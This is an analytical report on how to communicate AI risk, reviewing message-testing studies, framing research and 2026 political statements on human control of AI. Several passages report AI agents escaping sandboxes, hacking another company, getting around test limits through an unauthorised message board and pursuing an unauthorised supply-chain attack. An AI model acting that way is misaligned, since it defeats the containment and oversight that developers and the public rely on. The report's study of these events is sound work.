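In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux says the final stage might be irreversible because AI systems would have to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many institutions would be costly. He adds that the process "might not even feel like a loss", because each step could bring convenience or relief. His own sense of agency has grown, since he can build apps and simulations that he couldn't before. But he now sets out his own ideas before asking a model anything, because he worries that he'll tend to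 accept whatever it gives him.

Some evidence suggests that people can lose agency without minding. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated ratings to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for those that could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgements, or take over decisions that depend on the user's values. Even the most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any kind received more approval than average.

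In about 50 cases, people sent messages that the AI had drafted or coached them on, often to partners or relatives, and many later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". In another 50 or so, people came to believe conspiracy theories or other falsehoods that the AI had supported. Most of this second group expressed no regret, so a survey of how much control they felt they had would probably have missed them.

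These findings depend on a judgement about what counts as a loss of agency. Sharma and colleagues usually couldn't observe what users valued or did next, so they mostly measured the potential for harm. They also acknowledge that high approval could reflect a real wish to defer to someone else. Sturgeon and colleagues' test of whether chatbots support human agency has the same difficulty. A chatbot scores well for asking a question when a request is unclear, but an experienced user may prefer a sensible guess. Researchers who define agency without regard to what users want risk overruling people in the name of their own freedom, but those who rely only on what users want can't detect a loss that feels pleasant.

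People may also fear a loss that hasn't happened. Of the Americans in Anthropic's survey who worried about cognitive dependency, about a fifth said they would feel significant disruption if AI became unavailable the next day, compared with about a third of those who weren't worried. Disruption is an imperfect measure of cognitive dependency, because people can rely on a tool and still be able to think for themselves. But the result suggests that the people who worry about depending on AI are often not the ones who depend on it most.

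A regulator who relied on complaints would therefore respond to some losses of agency that haven't occurred and miss some real ones. For example, members of the loan committee would have little reason to complain about agenda control, because they would never see the applications the software had removed.

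## What tests of AI risk messages have found

Several groups have tested messages to help campaigners for stronger AI rules choose which harms to talk about. Warnings of human extinction usually rank last or close to it, while messages about harms that people can already see rank higher. But most of these tests asked people which messages they found persuasive, and few measured whether a message changed anyone's mind.

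### Choosing between messages

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (here, the risk that AI wipes out humanity). Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and the least compelling of four messages drawn at random.

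Messages about jobs scored highest, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk scored lowest. The three messages about children scored about equally well, but the mental-health average depended heavily on one unpopular message, in which AI was a good therapist until it made someone doubt what was real. Without that message, people picked the mental-health theme as best about as often as worst. Because each theme had only three messages, one badly written message can lower a whole theme's score, and the test can't rule out that this also happened with existential risk.

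Existential risk ranked worst or second worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's abstract puts it last "across all demographics".

The method also only ranks the messages. Participants have to pick a least compelling message even if all four, or none, made them want to phone their representative. The test had no control group, so it can't show how warnings of extinction affect people's concern.

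The researchers work for the campaign agency Blue State, the think tank Centre for Future Generations and the Seismic Foundation, which tries to make the public more aware of AI risk. They want policies against catastrophic risk, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about existential risk to fail. But Seismic had identified jobs and relationships as promising themes in an earlier survey, and the test supported its strategy of using them.

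Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result with three ideas from psychology. According to terror management theory, people reminded of death cling to their existing views and avoid the subject. People also underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of AI rapidly improving itself sound unrealistic. And they engage best with information they can connect to their own lives, which is difficult because nothing like an AI takeover has happened.

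The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that any of this applies to AI, and their results fit the first idea poorly. Weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet messages about them did moderately well. The theme of children was among the strongest, even though it repeatedly led focus group participants to mention teenagers who had killed themselves after using chatbots. In addition, *Many Labs 4* (Klein et al., 2022) failed to reproduce one of the classic findings of terror management theory.

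The personal connection idea fits better, but only if it includes connections to other people's lives. People without children ranked the children theme second, and people over 65, many of them presumably retired, responded strongly to messages about jobs, perhaps because they were thinking of their grandchildren. A simpler explanation for the low score is that many people think extinction is unlikely, as several polls cited in the paper suggest. People who don't believe a warning have little reason to act on it, even if they can think calmly about death.

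### From concern to action

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, came closer to measuring action. In a randomised trial published in March 2026, 3,467 British adults read about harms from AI and reported how willing they were to act on them. On the resulting index, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The scores appear to be relative to the top harm, so 14 doesn't mean 14% of people would act to prevent extinction.

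In its funding proposal on Manifund, a site where projects seek grants, Social Change Lab planned to compare eight groups in each of two countries and asked for $52,750. Its recent funders included the Joseph Rowntree Foundation and the Climate Emergency Fund. Its climate funding might raise doubts about its finding that environmental harm mobilised people most, but the researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to adjust the analysis to suit a funder.

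By the end of Social Change Lab's trial, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation, compared with about 3% in the experiment by Battiston and colleagues. The studies offered different petitions in different ways, so the gap doesn't show that Social Change Lab's messages were better. A total for all participants also can't show which harm led people to sign.

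Anger was the only emotion that predicted willingness to act. People were also more willing when a harm was happening now and when it affected others, especially those they felt responsible for. The trial didn't randomly assign anger, so people who were already inclined to protest may have been angrier about what they read.

Before the trial, Social Change Lab had named anger as a movement's first ingredient in an article for Waging Nonviolence (2025). The article gives the example of Robert Williams, a Black man in Detroit who was wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition system misidentified him. It says activists' response to the arrest forced cities such as San Francisco to ban the technology, but San Francisco passed its ban in May 2019, about eight months before the arrest.

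### Why job losses came first in one test and not in the other

The replacement frame is usually about jobs, and in surveys most people say they expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Messages about job losses beat every other theme in an American test, but scored well below messages about environmental harm in a later British one. Part of the reason may be that the American test had no environmental theme. Jobs might have come second there too if it had included a message about data centres and electricity bills.

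The focus groups that Trippenbach and colleagues describe suggest another reason. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A worker who takes a warning seriously may therefore sign up for a course instead of campaigning. This would fit Battiston and colleagues' finding that a pessimistic speech about jobs increased demand for political intervention but not willingness to sign a petition.

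Job losses may also lack the features associated with action in the British trial. They are often forecast rather than current, and there may be no one in particular to blame. A data centre, by contrast, has an owner, an address and a planning meeting that residents can attend. Nobody has tested this explanation. One test would be to compare responses to a general forecast of unemployment with responses to a story about a named company that replaced its staff last month.

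The ranking may not last, either. During the trial, the chatbot Grok caused a scandal by producing sexualised images of real people, and participants expressed anger about child safety more often in their written answers in the week the scandal peaked.

### What people say will persuade them

People can't always predict which messages will move them. In a climate study described in LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026), people said that polite messages would work better on them than urgent ones. But when the researchers and Extinction Rebellion UK advertised local events to more than 350,000 Facebook users, the urgent messages worked better. A message that wins a best-and-worst test could similarly fail when people see it in a busy news feed.

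Climate research also suggests how large an effect to expect. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* tested ten well-known strategies on 13,544 people. Six shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations. If AI messages work similarly, choosing the best theme could matter for a large campaign but won't turn many indifferent people into activists.

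For *The UK AI Compass* (Stone, 2026), YouGov surveyed 2,911 British adults in December 2025. Participants listened to recordings of five messages and used a dial to rate how persuasive each one was from moment to moment, with 50 as neutral. They gave each message a more considered rating afterwards.

| Message | What it proposed | Dial after 10 seconds | Rating afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Consent and payment before AI companies use people's work | 61.8 | 75.4 |
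| Independent regulator | Powers to test, audit and switch off unsafe systems | 61.4 | 72.7 |
| Workers | A seat at the table for workers and unions | 61.9 | 72.2 |
| Long-term risk | Human control of AI, with safeguards built now | 53.9 | 70.4 |
| Innovation and growth | A pro-innovation approach with risk-based rules | 62.5 | 67.1 |

The message about runaway long-term risks started with the lowest dial scores and never caught up. When people rated the messages afterwards, they put it above the message about innovation and only five points below the winner. Stone concludes that the argument fails as people hear it but benefits from thought. He may be partly right, but the copyright, regulator and workers messages were also rated higher afterwards than their average dial scores, in all six of the groups into which he divides the public. The long-term message gained more than those three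 in four of the groups, so reflection seems to have helped it only a little more than it helped the others.

Stone thinks the best messages succeeded because they named someone responsible, a concrete harm and a remedy. The innovation message named no one to blame, and the people most alarmed about AI supported it less after reflection. But the five messages were about different subjects, so people may have preferred the copyright message because they care about artists' pay. To tell which explanation is right, he would need to test versions of the same message with and without a culprit.

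Stone also interprets similar dips in the dial differently. When the workers message said that global corporations wanted to replace British workers with AI, two groups fell below 50. He takes this as disapproval of the corporations and therefore as a sign that the message was working. When the whole sample fell to 49.7 after the long-term message, he takes it as a drift towards disagreement. The dial alone doesn't show whether people disliked a prospect or the message describing it.

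Another of his comparisons contrasted losing work with losing agency. Participants chose between supporting innovators and reining in billionaires and wealthy corporations. In one version, the billionaires used AI to get richer at the expense of jobs and wages, and in the other they used it to "control too many aspects of our lives". Among the most alarmed group, 91% chose regulation in the jobs version and 85% in the control version. Among the most optimistic group, the figures were 31% and 42%. Neither version consistently drew more support for regulation. Billionaires were the culprits in both, which may have mattered more than the type of harm described.

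Stone's consultancy, Diffusion.Au, published the study, and he says that philanthropists paid for it without influencing the findings. The consultancy may have an interest in showing that wording matters, but the best and worst messages were only about eight points apart on a 100-point scale.

### A real incident in place of a prediction

People may reject warnings about losing control of AI because they find them implausible. In Stone's focus groups, one woman compared them to the scare over computers in the year 2000, and another said "you can just turn it off". *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the American research firm Engagious, suggests that a real incident can weaken this objection.

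Engagious ran focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women, who used dials to rate a script about AI risk as they listened. In July 2026, the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to be concerned about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't.

Before the second round in August, the full extent of an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, became public. An OpenAI model had escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, hacked others and acted deceptively. Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of these events. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. They no longer dismissed the script's future dangers as scaremongering, and Engagious calls the persuasive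 effect sizeable.

An executive's warning depends on listeners trusting someone who is still building the technology, and suspicious listeners may wonder whether he has a commercial motive. The incident requires less trust and offers a reply to anyone who says they would just turn the system off, because containment had already failed once. However, it doesn't show that AI could cause extinction, and a vivid story can make people overestimate how often such incidents happen.

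The comparison between the two rounds is informal. Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time, including an acknowledgement that the danger sounds like science fiction. These were focus groups, in which people can influence one another, and the published summary omits the number of participants and the client's name. The comparison gives better reason to test the idea in a randomised experiment than to estimate the size of any effect.

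The claim that "AI is making people dumber" did poorly in the first round because people who used AI didn't think it was making them dumber, though they did worry about children. Accepting the claim would mean admitting to a personal failing, which may be why people who think AI harms thinking in general exempt themselves. In the second round, Engagious used "AI is dehumanizing" instead, which did much better, slightly more so with liberals. This message describes something done to people, and it is vague enough to cover a chatbot that replaces a nurse, an automated job rejection or a teenager's artificial girlfriend. The vagueness may make the message easy to agree with, but it also makes it harder to know what people want done.

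Conservatives grudgingly accepted regulation after hearing about the risks, but preferred specific measures to "more regulation", which they associated with bureaucracy. These measures included risk tests by the Department of Energy, a duty to report incidents and a "kill switch" for emergencies. Liberals also liked the measures, but one woman asked who would be "regulating the regulators", and some doubted that companies would obey the rules or that the government would enforce them competently.

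A listener who hears "more regulation" has to imagine who will do what, and someone who distrusts the government will probably imagine something bad. A kill switch is more specific, so the listener has less to imagine. The British dial test is consistent with this. When the recording about an independent regulator reached the powers to test, audit and switch off systems, every group's score rose by 11 to 18 points in 12 seconds, and the gap between the most and least favourable groups shrank from 8.1 points to 2.7. In the same survey, 85% wanted stronger laws on AI, while 80% distrusted the government's ability to control it. Specific powers may give such people a reason to think that a law could work. In Witte's model, a frightening message needs this sense of efficacy.

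Engagious also tested an optimistic script that argued against regulation, and participants disbelieved many of its claims about health, food and the economy. This is weak evidence that optimistic messages fail, because a message-testing firm's version of the case against regulation may differ from an AI company's.

### Whether warnings of catastrophe distract people

Some critics fear that talk of extinction makes people care less about harms AI already causes, such as bias in hiring software. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. In three pre-registered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, participants read news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits.

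The headlines about catastrophe increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms, which worried people much more to begin with. This is better evidence about the effect of extreme warnings than any ranking of messages, because the researchers compared randomly assigned groups. It is consistent with Hou and colleagues' finding that an explicit warning made people gloomier about AI's effect on society.

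The result addresses only part of the criticism. People can worry about two things at once, but legislative committees have limited time and charities have limited money. An experiment on headlines can't show whether attention to extinction takes time or money away from other work.

It is unclear from surveys whether years of such warnings have changed public concern. According to posts on online forums in 2026, a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people found that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. But Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for Seismic, cite the same survey as evidence that concern has held steady at around 60%.

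Both claims go further than the evidence. Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025. A single survey can't show a fall over two years, so the earlier 67% must come from another source, perhaps with a different question or population. The case for stability has a similar weakness, because it depends on comparing Seismic's five countries with polls such as a 2023 British government survey.

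The definition of "concerned" can also greatly change a survey's result. In Stone's survey, 32% of people were extremely concerned about AI taking control of nuclear weapons. The figure rises to 53% if it includes those who were very concerned, and to 68% if it also includes the moderately concerned. If one year's figure included all three groups and a later year's included only the extremely concerned, concern would appear to have halved even if nobody had changed their mind. Until someone repeats the same question with comparable samples, it isn't safe to say that concern about loss of control has fallen or stayed level.

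### Whether to lead with extinction

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, warn of extinction in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, they had long considered persuading the public a distraction but recently started working on it seriously. Soares spoke at a protest in San Francisco in March 2026 that drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

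The low rankings don't refute their approach, because a message can come last of six and still persuade some people. Hoes and Gilardi found that catastrophic headlines raise concern. Campaigners may also need to persuade legislators more than the general public. ControlAI, a campaign group with three full-time staff, used warnings of extreme risk to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to publicly support AI safety measures.

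People may lose trust in a campaigner who talks only about jobs if they find out that the campaigner's main fear is extinction. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, has already complained that outsiders find it hard to know how far to trust the AI safety community's stated motives.

The commentator Anton Leicht worries that a popular movement built on everyone's complaints about AI would end up dropping existential risk. He also thinks that the demands that draw crowds, such as a halt to new data centres, don't always make good law. Unlike Yudkowsky and Soares, he rejects a popular movement altogether and would rather rely on experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation.

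Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, replies that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and the groups that organise will shape the law. McCoy says that if people worried about extinction stay out of ordinary politics, their concerns "will be left out". John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that warns the public about extinction, wants campaigners to approach parents and the neighbours of data centres first, and to take "side roads to get to the destination".

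Trippenbach and colleagues describe how public concern about narrower harms might lead to regulation of more dangerous AI systems. Anger about a chatbot's part in a teenager's suicide could produce a law that requires safety tests before release, independent audits and liability for harm. Regulators could later use the same powers against more dangerous systems. The researchers compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy merged into environmental policy. They acknowledge that a campaign might lead only to parental controls or age limits.

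The sizes of protests and petitions don't settle the argument. PauseAI's largest demonstration against extinction risk, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while a petition against one proposed data centre in Pennsylvania gathered more than 1,800 signatures. Signing a petition is easier than travelling to a march, though, and residents who stop a data centre may have no interest in how a developer tests its models.

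Leading with everyday harms probably wins over more of the general public, but no test shows that those people later support rules against catastrophe. Engagious' script tried to build that support in one sitting, moving from jobs and children to the escaped model, then to future catastrophe and finally to the rules. The script did better when it included the escaped model, but nobody has randomly varied the order to see whether starting with catastrophe would do worse.

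The choice of proposed rule may matter more than the order. In the first round, participants supported the proposed measures whether or not they worried about future catastrophe. A campaigner who fears extinction and a parent who fears chatbots could both support safety tests before release, but an age limit on companion chatbots would satisfy only the parent.

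## What communicators can do about the fear of losing agency

The FrameWorks Institute, an American non-profit that researches how to talk about social issues, advises campaigners to describe AI as a computer process that people design, run and can control. This description seems to make people feel less helpless. It also calms their fear that AI will take over, a fear that some AI researchers and politicians consider justified.

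### Four public mindsets

FrameWorks began by interviewing 25 Americans for two hours each to find out how people think about AI (Conklin, L’Hôte and colleagues, 2021, *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI*). The interviewees drew on all three ideas of tool, partner and replacement. They compared technology to spoons and hammers, thought of smart devices as personal assistants, and kept coming back to whether AI would replace people.

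In *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), a guide for campaigners, FrameWorks describes four "cultural mindsets", or sets of assumptions that people rarely examine:

- AI as innovation: technology exists to make life easier, so AI is basically good.
- AI versus humans: AI stands in opposition to people, works without them, and will take their jobs and make them lazier.
- AI as a consumer product: AI is a luxury that some people can afford and others can't.
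- Bad actors, not rigged systems: AI is objective, so any harm must come from someone misusing it.

One person can hold several of these attitudes at once. A nurse may enjoy using a chatbot, fear that it will replace her, and blame any harm it does on people who misuse it.

The "AI versus humans" mindset is closest to the fear of losing agency. FrameWorks objects that it hides the people who choose an AI system's data and act on its results. Someone who believes AI runs itself sees nobody to hold responsible.

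The "bad actors" mindset resembles the version of the tool frame that compares AI to a hammer. Interviewees who saw technology as a tool reasoned that harm came from the user, and they wanted training for users and self-regulation by technology companies. They also wanted the government to monitor companies, but mainly to catch those with bad intentions. Their reasoning is some evidence that people draw conclusions about blame from the tool frame without prompting, although 25 interviews can't show how many people do.

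### What FrameWorks tested

The FrameWorks Institute's methods supplement describes four kinds of test:

- Pilot survey: 250 people answered nine questions about AI, read one of five definitions, and answered the same questions again.
- Survey experiments: between July 2022 and March 2023, 7,867 American adults in three waves read one of 32 short messages, or no message, and then answered questions.
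- Interviews: 50 people discussed metaphors for AI in December 2022, and another 50 discussed messages about power and human harm in August 2024.
- Focus groups: 36 people in six groups discussed definitions, values and examples in August 2023.

All five definitions in the pilot described AI as something that finds patterns or connections in large amounts of data. Of the two that worked best, one called AI "a computer process" for identifying such patterns, and the other added that AI "does not have awareness or consciousness like humans do". Across the pilot, 21% of people said that reading a definition had changed their understanding of AI.

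The pilot had no control group, so changes in people's answers could have come from answering the same questions twice. One question was whether AI can develop a consciousness, and some participants had read shortly before that AI has none. A participant who then disagreed may have been repeating the definition without believing it. FrameWorks later compared both definitions with a control group in a survey experiment, but the supplement gives no effect sizes for either.

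The evidence that denying AI consciousness reassures people comes from the focus groups and interviews. Some participants had argued that AI thinks for itself and could one day "take over". FrameWorks reports that they were "seemingly reassured" by the statement that AI isn't conscious, and began to talk about AI as a technology that people can control. This is the researchers' impression of a small number of conversations.

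The survey experiments provide more reliable numbers. FrameWorks called an effect marginal if its p-value was between 0.05 and 0.10, which is weaker evidence than researchers usually require.

| Message | Belief | Change compared with no message |
|---|---|---|
| Biased data produce biased results (two versions) | AI is unbiased | About −3% for each version |
| Biased data produce biased results (two versions) | Biased AI causes harm | +3% to +7% |
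| People are involved at every stage (two versions) | AI doesn't need humans | −4.4% and −6.2%, one of them marginal |
| AI echoes society's biases | Biased generative AI causes harm | +1.8%, not significant |
| AI echoes the interests of powerful people | Biased generative AI causes harm | +6.5% |
| AI amplifies society's biases | AI is unbiased | −4.0% |
| AI amplifies society's biases | Biased AI causes harm | +3.6%, marginal |

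These effects are modest. FrameWorks scored beliefs from 0 to 100 but reports "percent change" without explaining whether that means points on the scale or a proportion of the control group's score. If it means a proportion and the control group averaged 60, the 6.5% increase would be 3.9 points.

The experiments can't show that the metaphors caused these changes, because the control group read nothing. People who read that AI "echoes" the interests of the powerful also read that powerful people have lots of control and everyone else has very little. They might have responded the same way to a message that made this point without mentioning an echo. One wave included echo and amplifier messages that were otherwise almost identical, so comparing them would have shown whether the choice of metaphor matters, but the supplement compares messages only with the control group.

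Some of the results may also be due to chance. If FrameWorks compared all 32 messages with the control group on all five sets of questions, it made 160 comparisons. Even if no message had any effect, about eight of those would look statistically significant. The supplement describes no correction for this, and its charts show only results that support the recommendations.

The FrameWorks Institute has not published the results that would be most useful for this subject. It asked people whether they supported various AI policies, and whether "we, as a society, can reduce bias in AI", a question about efficacy. In its toolkit *Communicating the Social Implications of AI* (August 2026), FrameWorks tells campaigners that talking about power increases support for regulation and oversight, but it gives no figures.

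The surveys began four months before the release of ChatGPT and ended in March 2023, so we can learn little from them about people who now use AI every day. They were also about bias, and included no questions about whether people could lose control of an AI system. FrameWorks wanted to explain how prediction software can discriminate. Its results give some support to its advice on that, but only weak support to any advice about how to discuss more powerful AI.

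### Reassurance and warning

FrameWorks considers it a success when communicators calm fears of an AI takeover. It wants people to see AI as "something humans control rather than a force that will take over the world". In its toolkit, it advises communicators not to lead with stories of an unstoppable force or describe AI as if it had its own intentions or agency. FrameWorks argues that such language makes people fatalistic and distracts them from harms that AI already causes.

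Hoes and Gilardi's experiments provide some evidence against the second of those arguments, since headlines about catastrophe didn't reduce concern about immediate harms. The first is plausible, but a frightening message can also be true. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, thinks there is a greater than 10% chance that AI could threaten the human species within ten years, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. But experts disagree about when, if ever, AI systems that actively escape human control will become a significant risk, according to the House of Lords Library.

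An opinion piece on PoliticsHome, *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, gives advice almost opposite to the toolkit's. It argues that science fiction about uncontrollable AI now "meets science fact", and that Britain must prepare for the possibility that developers can't reliably control their most advanced systems.

Events in 2026 make that possibility hard to dismiss. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of a parliamentary committee recounted how OpenAI's agents got around the limits on a test by communicating through an unauthorised message board, and then hacked Hugging Face in July. In October, the UK government's AI Security Institute published an analysis of why Anthropic's model Mythos 5 had pursued an unauthorised software supply-chain attack.

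On 29 November, the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as saying there are "no known methods" for making a model reliably do what its developers intend. They added that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on more capable systems.

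FrameWorks' reassurance combines three claims that need separate checks. One is that AI isn't conscious. Even if that's true, it doesn't mean people can control AI. A computer virus can spread against its author's wishes without being conscious, and OpenAI's agents didn't need to be conscious to get around a test. Focus group participants who stopped worrying about a takeover because AI isn't conscious may therefore have been reassured for a bad reason.

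Another claim, that people are involved at every stage, is still broadly true, but less so than in 2023. Faisal reports that Anthropic said AI led 26% of its research and development work. People set up and supervise that work, but a message saying that humans choose the data, write the programs and check the results now leaves out part of how companies develop AI.

The third claim, that people can control AI, depends on the system. A council can stop using software that scores families for risk, although this may be inconvenient. It is much less certain that a developer can keep an advanced agent within its limits, as the July incident showed.

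Communicators can resolve part of the conflict by distinguishing responsibility from control. A company that runs a test is responsible for the limits it sets, even if its agents get past them. A campaigner can therefore tell people that companies make these decisions and that voters can influence the rules companies follow. This can give people a sense that they can act, without claiming that every system is under control. Some of the conflict remains, because people who expect AI to escape control soon will want to add that time is short, and FrameWorks could reasonably reply that urgency can leave people feeling helpless.

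### "Humans must remain in control"

On 30 November 2026, the British government and OpenAI's leaders warned about AI in very similar language. Burnham told a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", and OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published a statement called *People must remain in control of the future*.

The words "retain" and "remain" imply that people have control now. Some listeners may find this reassuring, while others may take it as a warning that they are about to lose that control. The institute's letter suggests that control of the most advanced models is already incomplete, so the sentence works better as a goal than as a description.

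It also doesn't specify which humans. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) quotes Burnham as saying that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future. He called for an international agreement with four "guardrails":

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
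3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good.

The second and third guardrails are specific enough to check whether companies comply. The first describes the result everyone wants, which the institute says nobody yet knows how to guarantee. The fourth is about the public's feelings, and people could feel confident in an unsafe system.

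The government has less power than its language suggests. The institute can't legally make companies share their models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, so it depends on the companies' goodwill. AJ Bell cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic withheld its latest model from the institute. Burnham has asked companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help. A voter who hears "humans must always retain control" could easily assume that the government can enforce it.

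OpenAI's statement draws on both the idea of AI as an extension of people and the fear of losing control. Altman and Brockman want AI to "maximize human empowerment", and give this as a reason both to keep building it and to limit it. They propose limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, may exceed human ability. These limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026) quotes their warning that even a perfectly aligned system, one that shares its makers' aims, might be beyond human control if it far exceeded human understanding.

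Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the statement leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, and what would happen to one that didn't. Downes (2026), a Canadian writer on learning and technology, calls it "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That goes a little too far, because Altman and Brockman do say that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI also says it paused work on its strongest models in September because an agent had broken out of a training sandbox. But until someone outside the company can check the threshold, the people doing that monitoring will in practice be those who run OpenAI.

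Altman said that control could pass to AI "by accident or design", according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). These two dangers need different remedies. Stronger containment might prevent an accident, but it wouldn't stop a bank from deliberately giving AI systems most of the seats on its loan committee. If communicators say only that "humans must remain in control", people can't tell which danger they want to prevent.

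The closest test of this language is the British dial study. In it, a message about human control of AI ended up rated slightly below one that proposed a regulator with specific powers. The two messages differed in many ways, so the study can't show whether naming the powers accounted for the gap in ratings.

### Five practices

The evidence suggests five things communicators can do about the fear of losing agency, each graded by its support. "Tested" means a randomised experiment on AI messages supports the practice. "Inferred" means the support comes from interviews, focus groups or research on other subjects, and "untested" means it comes only from theory or argument. Experiments that would change some of these grades may already exist.

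| Practice | Grade | Reason for the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Name who decides | Tested, for one belief | Messages about human involvement made people less likely to think AI doesn't need humans |
| Pair a danger with a specific remedy | Inferred | Health warnings have larger effects when they include efficacy, and focus groups preferred specific measures to "more regulation" |
| Present oversight as people's power over companies and systems | Inferred | In FrameWorks' interviews, messages about power led people to suggest rules for the industry |
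| Tell users what they keep | Untested | Reactance theory predicts less resistance if a message doesn't threaten a freedom |
| Match the frame to the system | Untested | The case rests on accuracy, and nobody has shown that it persuades people |

Communicators can identify who decides by saying "people" or by naming a company. FrameWorks tested messages that referred to "a team of humans", so its results don't show that naming a particular company works better. Naming a company tells readers where to direct a complaint, but naming the wrong one could be unfair or defamatory.

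FrameWorks may already have the data to strengthen the evidence for the second practice. In the second wave of its survey experiments, one message only criticised how companies develop and use AI. Two others made almost the same criticism and also described better rules. Comparing the messages would show whether adding a remedy makes people feel more able to act, but FrameWorks hasn't published the results. Conklin and colleagues advise campaigners to explain what regulation would look like in practice and to compare it with familiar rules, such as those on seat belts.

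The remedy a message proposes also has to address the danger it describes. A warning about agents escaping during a company's tests shouldn't end with a call to label AI-generated pictures. Even testing before release would come too late if the model escaped during training.

Communicators will find it harder to present oversight as giving people power when those people distrust the government, as most Americans do on AI. People who are told that a regulator will give them control may hear a promise to give control to officials. A right to have a person reconsider an automated decision is a better example, because citizens can use it themselves. When discussing a regulator, communicators could explain how the public would hold it to account, for instance through published inspection reports.

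Telling users what they would keep could backfire by making them think about losing a chatbot when that hadn't occurred to them. It may also be unnecessary for many users, because in Anthropic's survey, Americans who used AI every day wanted about as much government involvement as everyone else. This reassurance seems most useful when a proposal sounds like a ban. It also has to be true, so a campaigner who wants a regulator to be able to suspend existing chatbots can't tell people they will keep theirs.

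Communicators can match the frame to the system by asking what the software does. FrameWorks' definition suits a program that scores families for risk, because such a program finds patterns in past records. But the definition omits the most important feature of an agent, its ability to take actions such as writing code and sending messages. Comparing the agent to a new clerk would convey that better.

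A description of AI as something that merely supports human decisions could become misleading between one campaign and the next. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports AI Security Institute findings that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own had been doubling every eight months, and by February was doubling in under five.

### A rewritten warning

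An invented leaflet, introduced earlier to compare theories of how people react, shows how the practices might work together. It read: "AI is already making decisions about your life. You must stop using chatbots until the government has tested them." The leaflet doesn't say who is responsible, confuses decision-making software with chatbots, and gives readers an order. The following version is an untested illustration for British readers:

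> This year, an AI agent escaped from the closed system in which OpenAI was training it. OpenAI decided for itself whether to pause its work. You can ask your MP to support a law that would require companies selling new AI models in Britain to let independent inspectors examine their training safeguards and publish what they find. The law would cover only new models, so you could keep using the chatbot you have now.

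The new version names the company and describes a real event. It refers to an agent's escape without claiming that the agent wanted to be free. Inspecting training safeguards addresses the same kind of danger, and publication would let the public see whether companies and inspectors were doing their jobs. The last sentence lists what users keep, but it would be honest only if the proposed law exempted existing products.

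The new version could still fail. Readers may distrust inspectors, care more about jobs, or decide that OpenAI's pause proves companies can regulate themselves. They may also ignore the new version just because it is longer than the old one.

A trial could randomly assign people to read the old leaflet, the new one, or one of several versions of the new one, each with a different practice left out. It should measure whether readers feel able to act and whether they support the law. It should also check what they believe about the danger, because a leaflet that made people feel powerful by convincing them that AI agents can't escape would have misinformed them.

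### When a less accurate frame works better

Every frame leaves something out, so an omission isn't necessarily dishonest. FrameWorks acknowledges that its definition doesn't capture every technical detail. It also warns that denying AI consciousness may make AI seem objective and free of error, and advises campaigners to explain bias as well.

An omission matters if it would change the reader's decision. A parent who wants to challenge a child-welfare score doesn't need to know that some AI agents hack other companies, but a voter deciding whether developers need stronger containment does. A campaigner who tries to avoid frightening that voter by telling him only that AI finds patterns in data is misleading him.

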